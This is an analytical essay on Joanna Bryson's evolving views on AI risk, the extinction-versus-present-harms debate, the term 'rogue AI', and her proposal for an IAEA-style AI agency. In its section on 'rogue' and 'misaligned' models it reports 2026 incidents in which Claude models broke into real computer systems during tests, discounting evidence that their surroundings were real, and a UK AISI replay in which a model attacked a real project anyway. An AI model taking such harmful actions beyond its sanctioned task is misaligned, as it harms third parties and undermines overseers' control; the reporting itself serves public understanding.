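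Häggström cites two early studies. Erich Grunewald looked at what happened in 2023 after extinction risk became big news. President Biden's executive order on AI that October still covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Two large foundations kept funding groups working on present harms, and well-known critics of AI companies gained Twitter followers at least as fast as before. He also analysed Google searches. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. He could not distinguish most of the other effects from zero.

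Grunewald calls his evidence weak. He also works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction. His search analysis assumes that no hidden factor drives interest in both subjects, which he admits is unrealistic. Interest in AI of every kind also grew enormously that year, so work on present harms could have gained attention and still received less than it would have otherwise.

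In the other study, an experiment titled *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?*, Friedrich (2023) asked students about AI safety and AI bias, and varied which subject came first. Students who began with AI safety were no less concerned about bias, and they gave more support to policies against it. But there were only 82 respondents, and only one of six comparisons (three measures, each tested in both directions) showed a significant effect. Six independent tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one such result about 26% of the time even if the order made no difference.

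Hoes and Gilardi (2025) have since published a much larger study, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, based on three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The catastrophe headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe.

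One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses, and Hoes and Gilardi did not find it again in their third and largest experiment.

This is good evidence that ordinary readers can worry about both, but weaker evidence about ministers, editors and funders, who have to divide limited time and money over several years. The 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain offers some support for Bryson's complaint, because three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other international and national bodies were already handling harms such as bias.

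Aside from the concern about distraction, talk of extinction may also fail to get people to act, which matters to campaigners. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a 2025 study, tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best.

Even if talk of extinction did take attention from other harms, whether that was a mistake would depend on how likely extinction is. The risk would deserve no attention if it were practically zero, but a good deal if it were a few per cent.

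### "Rogue" and "misaligned" models

Bryson objected to the phrase "killer robots" because it encourages the public to see robots as sentient competitors, which protects the people and organisations who are really responsible. The same objection could be made to "rogue AI", a phrase that became common in 2026 after AI models broke into real computer systems during tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents involving its Claude models. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had connected them to the open internet. As is standard in these tests, the models were running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on released versions. One incident took place in January, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

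The misconfiguration and the seven-month delay were human failures, and a reader would not guess them from a headline like TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026). But something was also wrong with the models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour, which it calls motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic later assessed the behaviour as misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

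A separate test suggests that better network settings would not have been enough. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a Claude model internet access, and the model attacked a real software project. The institute then replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. According to the institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks, although newer models attacked less often. Someone who refused on principle to say the model was at fault would have trouble describing this result and might fix only the network.

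Calling a car's brakes defective doesn't excuse the manufacturer, and the defect is usually why the manufacturer has to pay. "Misaligned" can likewise name a defect in a product. "Rogue" is a worse word because it suggests that the machine chose to break away from its makers.

Experts disagree about whether to call such systems rogue. In a November discussion published by AIhub (2026), prompted by a similar incident with an OpenAI model, Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University was willing to use the word in the sense that people may be unable to stop them, as with old computer viruses that still circulate. He also faulted OpenAI for poor monitoring. Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen thought companies used the term to escape blame. She compared them to someone who brings an untrainable dog to a playground on a weak leash and, when it bites a child, protests that the dog is wild.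 Hadi Hosseini of Penn State doubted that software has agency and said the company had designed the agent badly and failed to test it.

Rina Dechter, of the University of California, Irvine, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted responsibility. Their admission counts against the idea that talk of rogue or misaligned models always hides the developer's responsibility. But Slavkovik replied that nothing had happened to the companies afterwards, and Dietterich added that nobody was taking them to court, "yet". An admission without a penalty would not satisfy Bryson's account of responsibility, in which people hold one another to account through penalties that hurt.

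The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would add such a penalty by making developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A court could accept that nobody at the company intended a break-in and still make the company pay. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It therefore addresses both Bryson's concern about responsibility and the concern about losing control of AI. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, recommend that AI ethics and AI safety researchers look for problems like this that they can work on together.

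Liability alone is not enough. An AI company, like the delivery robot with its €10,000, could not pay for a disaster far larger than its assets, and after an extinction nobody would be left to sue. The evaluators and the limits on capabilities matter more for such risks than the right to compensation, because they can take effect before the damage is done.

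## Whether her view changed after large language models

Bryson has publicly changed her mind before. She gave up the slave metaphor, and she came to doubt her earlier view that people would stop seeing robots as moral agents after some experience with them. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave her a much bigger reason to reconsider, because anyone could now hold a fluent conversation with a machine on almost any subject.

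To change her view on moral standing, Bryson would have to accept that people owe something to an existing AI system, or that they do not know whether it suffers. To change her view on catastrophe, she would have to take seriously the possibility that AI escapes human control without anyone intending it. Admitting that AI can do more than she expected, or backing rules she had not backed before, could also count as a change. Applying all the same claims to different subjects would be only a change of emphasis.

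### The LaMDA essay

The debate about chatbots and sentience began a few months before ChatGPT, when a Google engineer claimed in early June 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become human-like and deserved ethical consideration. Bryson responded that month with an essay in *WIRED*. According to Hertie School's *Joanna Bryson writes about the future of AI in Wired*, she argued for transparent algorithms, so that people would understand that apparently sentient programs are intelligent but not human. She also suggested that what makes humans difficult to replace is a better measure of their worth than raw intelligence.

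None of this changed her view of moral standing. She had always defined intelligence broadly enough to include simple machines, and the point about replacement dates from 2010, when she advised backing up every robot. Dennett, who had argued for being generous with moral standing, called the essay the best piece he had read on the "(over-)reaction" to the engineer. He and Bryson apparently agreed about LaMDA, though they disagreed about what to do when a machine might be sentient.

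Her warning did become more urgent. In *The Limits of Artificial Agency*, slides for a talk at a conference on autonomous agents, Bryson (2026) quotes the essay's argument that "even expert engineers can fool themselves" into seeing a moral patient in a "stochastic parrot". She wrote that if they can, people cannot protect themselves from "negligent or malevolent products". In 2010 she had mostly warned owners about wasting their own time and attention.

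"Stochastic parrot", a nickname for language models from a 2021 paper, suggests a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. That is hard to reconcile with Bryson's own research. In 2017 she, Aylin Caliskan and Arvind Narayanan showed in *Science* that software trained on large collections of text picks up human prejudices along with the meanings of words. In *Posts tagged Ethics and Policy*, a set of notes on her papers, Bryson explains that meaning is just how people use a word, so AI "absorbs true meaning, including prejudice". On this view a language model does capture meaning and must differ from a person in some other way. Fluent chatbots were therefore less of a problem for her theory than for one that treats language as the mark of a person.

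### The letters of 2023

Two public letters made extinction risk a mainstream subject in 2023. In the first, published in March, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 33,000 people signed it. At the end of May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of all three leading AI labs signed it, according to *AI 14 a very good sentence*.

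On 31 May, Bryson posted about "the letter" on Twitter, now X. Häggström cites her post as an example of the conspiracy theory that people raise safety concerns to distract from the real issues. His citation gives only the opening words, "The letter was published to coincide with…". These words concern timing, but they do not identify the event or show what motive she saw behind it, so they are not enough to support his label.

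Suspicion about motives would not have been new for her. On her CV, Bryson (2025) lists a Spanish interview from May 2019 whose headline, in quotation marks, is the claim that a group of billionaires is spending heavily to spread the idea that AI is a threat. The headline of a Portuguese interview published on 28 May 2023, just before the extinction statement, quotes her as saying that "we" have found a way to scare people with AI.

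The CV also contains her most direct comment on extinction from that year. By her own summary, she told the news agency AFP in June 2023 that people could turn AI into a "horrible, awful weapon", but that such abuse did not amount to an existential threat. Her comment covers only people using AI to do harm, whereas many who signed the statement were worried about a system doing harm that nobody wanted.

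Bryson had made the same distinction in 2018, as a co-author of *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. She recalls that, apart from attending the meeting, her main contribution was to insist on the words "use of" in the title.

### An atomic agency for AI

Bryson made her largest policy proposal of the period that summer, with David Backovsky, who worked on international security at the Hertie School. In *Going Nuclear?* (Backovsky and Bryson, 2023), they called for a central international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was backing a similar idea, and they named him among its supporters.

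They argued mainly from the failures of existing institutions. Bryson had spent three years as one of Germany's nominated experts at the Global Partnership on AI, a body that France and Canada launched in 2020 and that had 29 members by 2023. At the Trump administration's insistence, its terms of reference ruled out developing "high-level AI norms or policy". Its steering committee read this to mean that experts could not study the governance of AI at all. The experts had to invent their own projects, had little contact with the governments that had nominated them, and attended the first two annual meetings as an audience. Meanwhile, the OECD, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union were competing for the same role.

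Backovsky and Bryson thought the IAEA had strengths these bodies lacked. It has the expertise to audit public and private installations, runs its own world-class laboratories, and combines technical and political work. Its secretariat is independent enough for countries to accept it as an impartial mediator. In 2003, for example, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, contradicted the United States by telling the UN Security Council that his inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq.

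They also argued that an AI agency would need years to build up its skills and reputation, which is a reason to start it before countries agree on what it should enforce. The IAEA had that time, because it was founded in 1957 and did not have to police the Non-Proliferation Treaty until the treaty came into force in 1970. They cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as evidence that reluctant governments can change their minds. The Reagan administration rejected the idea of such a body in 1985, but helped to found one in 1988.

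Critics of comparing AI to nuclear technology had said that AI spreads more easily and that its paths to disaster are less clear. Backovsky and Bryson accepted both differences but thought they mattered less than the design of the agency. They replied that computing is physical, since it needs chips, energy and buildings, and that American export controls on advanced chips already resemble controls on nuclear equipment.

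This reply works for training, which takes large data centres that inspectors could find. It works less well once a model exists, because people can copy a model's files but not uranium. Nuclear inspectors can also measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, whereas AI inspectors would first have to agree on what to measure, because it is uncertain how AI might cause a disaster.

The article makes no argument based on the risk of extinction or loss of control. Backovsky and Bryson describe AI as one of several "potentially dangerous technologies" and say that, like nuclear power, it can cause problems but has far more potential to help solve them. Altman proposed the institution in a post about governing superintelligence, so he and Bryson could both support it and still disagree about what it should do, such as whether it should ever stop a company from training a model that had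 not yet harmed anyone. The article leaves open what a future treaty should forbid.

They did reject treating AI as a natural entity. The Global Partnership was apparently meant to be an AI version of the IPCC, with a new science of "machine behaviour" to study AI as climatologists study the climate. They objected that AI, unlike a climate that exists whatever governments decide, is "a set of engineering techniques" whose character depends on the rules around it. A panel that only observes AI would treat people's decisions as facts of nature.

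That is a good argument against a body that only observes, but the agency they proposed would also need to study machine behaviour. Engineers crash-test cars even though people designed every part of them. Testing matters even more for trained models, because nobody writes their behaviour directly. The UK AI Security Institute learned how its Claude model treated real targets only by replaying the test.

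The proposal counts as a change in policy because her earlier recommendations relied mostly on product law, professional standards and regulation by individual governments or the EU. But she had been working on international governance since at least 2020, and the article cites her frustration with the Global Partnership as a reason for the proposal and does not cite a new estimate of the danger.

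### Transparency and its limits

Bryson had long tried to counter over-identification by helping people understand the machine, and around this time she became more precise about what that could achieve. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a simple chatbot called ELIZA, and was disturbed when his secretary seemed to think it understood her. Bryson points out in a note on a 2023 paper that the secretary knew ELIZA was a chatbot. Labelling AI as AI, as the EU's AI Act requires, may therefore help less than the transparency rules in the EU's laws on data protection and online services.

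She and her colleagues also tested transparency in a 2024 pilot study that compared people's impressions of Pepper, a humanoid robot, with and without a display of its goals and behaviour. According to Bryson's slides, the display helped people understand the robot, made it seem less autonomous and gave them a greater sense of human control. But according to the study's abstract, people may attribute more agency to a robot that shows its goals. The results are preliminary, and someone can understand that humans control a machine and still see it as an agent.

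### Concessions on ability and control

In *Governing society with flexible AI*, an editorial in *Science*, Bryson (2024) argued that policy can put human agency first "even in an age of artificial intelligence". In *Generative AI use and human agency*, Bryson (2025) repeated that penalties do not work on AI and told users that they must answer for whatever they produce with it. She compared AI to art, which can be good or bad but is not an artist.

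In the post, Bryson makes her clearest concession about AI's capability, writing that generative AI "produces above average human output, but typically not top human output". This weakens her 1998 defence of the idea of over-identification, which relied on the public overestimating machines.

Her assessment also dates from February 2025, and METR's time horizons have lengthened greatly since then. She says users must either be expert enough to recognise good output or check it independently. This rule becomes harder to follow as models improve. Someone who uses AI for work beyond their own ability has to check the output independently, which for some tasks may take longer than the work itself. Bryson accepts this, and twice reminds readers that they do not have to use generative AI.

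She made a more important concession in April 2025, in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, written with Katie Evans and Scott Robbins. They argued that "collaboration" is the wrong word for work between people and AI, because at least one human always chooses the machine's ends. But in the paper's abstract, they accept that a machine may have "a significant degree of independence" in how it achieves those ends. Ten years earlier, Bryson had written that people have "total control" over the form and function of artefacts.

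People can seriously lose control of an AI system even if it chooses only the means to a goal they set. In the incidents Anthropic disclosed in 2026, the Claude models broke into real systems while pursuing an exercise that people had set them. The paper's distinction shows why a human should still answer for the damage, but not that the human can prevent it.

### The 2026 talks

Bryson's slides for the 2026 conference are the fullest recent statement of her position. They describe a chatbot "friend" as a stack of parts. The bottom layer is a foundation model that developers derive from human culture, and the next is "guardrails" (training that suppresses unwanted answers). Each user then adds their own memory and prompts, which the slides multiply by two billion users. Bryson calls the result "by no means autonomous".

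The same slides define a nation's autonomy as the extent to which it controls what happens within its borders, and describe autonomy as a matter of degree. If this also applies to software, "by no means" is too strong. A system that works unsupervised for a day has more autonomy than one that answers a single question, even if both depend on a company's servers.

In the slides, Bryson repeats her 2010 rule that people should build AI to which they have no moral obligations. She also sorts things by whether they are unique and vulnerable and whether they can know and carry out the law. Most humans meet both tests and have rights and obligations, while animals meet only the first and are owed welfare. She puts "badly designed AI (e.g. no autosave)" in the same group as animals, so she still accepts that a careless builder could create something people would have to look after.

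This test does not mention suffering, which makes it easier to apply than a test for consciousness. It could also give awkward results for chatbots. A companion chatbot with years of memories of one user is unique, and it is vulnerable if the company can delete it without a backup. By Bryson's test, the company may have created a moral patient by failing to keep a backup, whether or not the chatbot feels anything.

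Her view of superintelligence has hardly changed. In a 2015 paper responding to Bostrom, she presented AI as an ordinary part of a human culture that was "apocalyptic enough in its own right". In the 2026 slides, she writes "The 'intelligence explosion' is us" and "We're the Paperclips". She also warns that the mystification of AI may make it easier for people to cause political collapse, commit war crimes and reduce the ability to deal with environmental crises.

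Bryson now writes slightly less confidently about controlling AI. While at Bath, she accepted in *Artificial intelligence can scientists stop negative outcomes* that nobody can guarantee against mistakes, but thought "so far we're doing pretty well". In a 2019 chapter, Bryson and Theodorou called the legal and technical problems of control "fairly well understood and amenable to engineering", and said the real difficulty was finding the political will. Her recent chapter for a NATO series still concludes that human oversight is possible. But it also discusses "recent apparent failures and other causes for concern", according to Hertie School's *Human-centred control of AI is both possible and necessary* (2026).

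By September 2026 she was putting more weight on dependence. The abstract in Max Planck Law's *How and Why Maintain Human Agency and Digital Sovereignty* says that AI promises to speed up human progress, but that careless use has lowered quality and created dependencies that transfer power. It adds that AI systems express capital and existing human culture, "not personality". The point about culture follows from her 2017 research on language, while the one about capital makes her earlier argument about responsibility more political by drawing attention to who owns the system and gains from people relying on it.

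### Early and late positions

| Question | Before 2022 | 2022 to 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral standing | Do not build AI to which people owe obligations | Same rule; AI without backups may be owed welfare | None |
| AI takeover | Human culture is the runaway superintelligence | "We're the Paperclips"; abuse of AI is not an existential threat | None |
| Probability of extinction from AI | No statement found | No figure found | Unknown |
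| Date of superintelligence | No forecast found | No forecast found | Unknown |
| Capability | The public greatly overestimates machines (1998) | Above average human output, but typically not the best (2025) | Some |
| Human control | "Total control" over artefacts (2015); control is an engineering problem (2019) | Machines may choose their means (2025); oversight is possible despite "apparent failures" (2026) | Slight |
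| Policy | Product law, standards and transparency | Adds a central international agency (2023) | Clear |
| Main emphasis | Misplaced blame and wasted attention | Also ownership, dependence and inequality | Clear |

Statements missing from this record are weaker evidence of Bryson's views than those it includes. Her CV lists about two dozen press appearances between January and early July 2023 alone, and she may have given a forecast or a probability in one of them. A forecast still matters to her argument, because if controlling AI is an engineering problem held back mainly by a lack of political will, people need enough time to find the will and do the engineering. An agency that takes 13 years to mature would be little use against a danger that arrives in three years.
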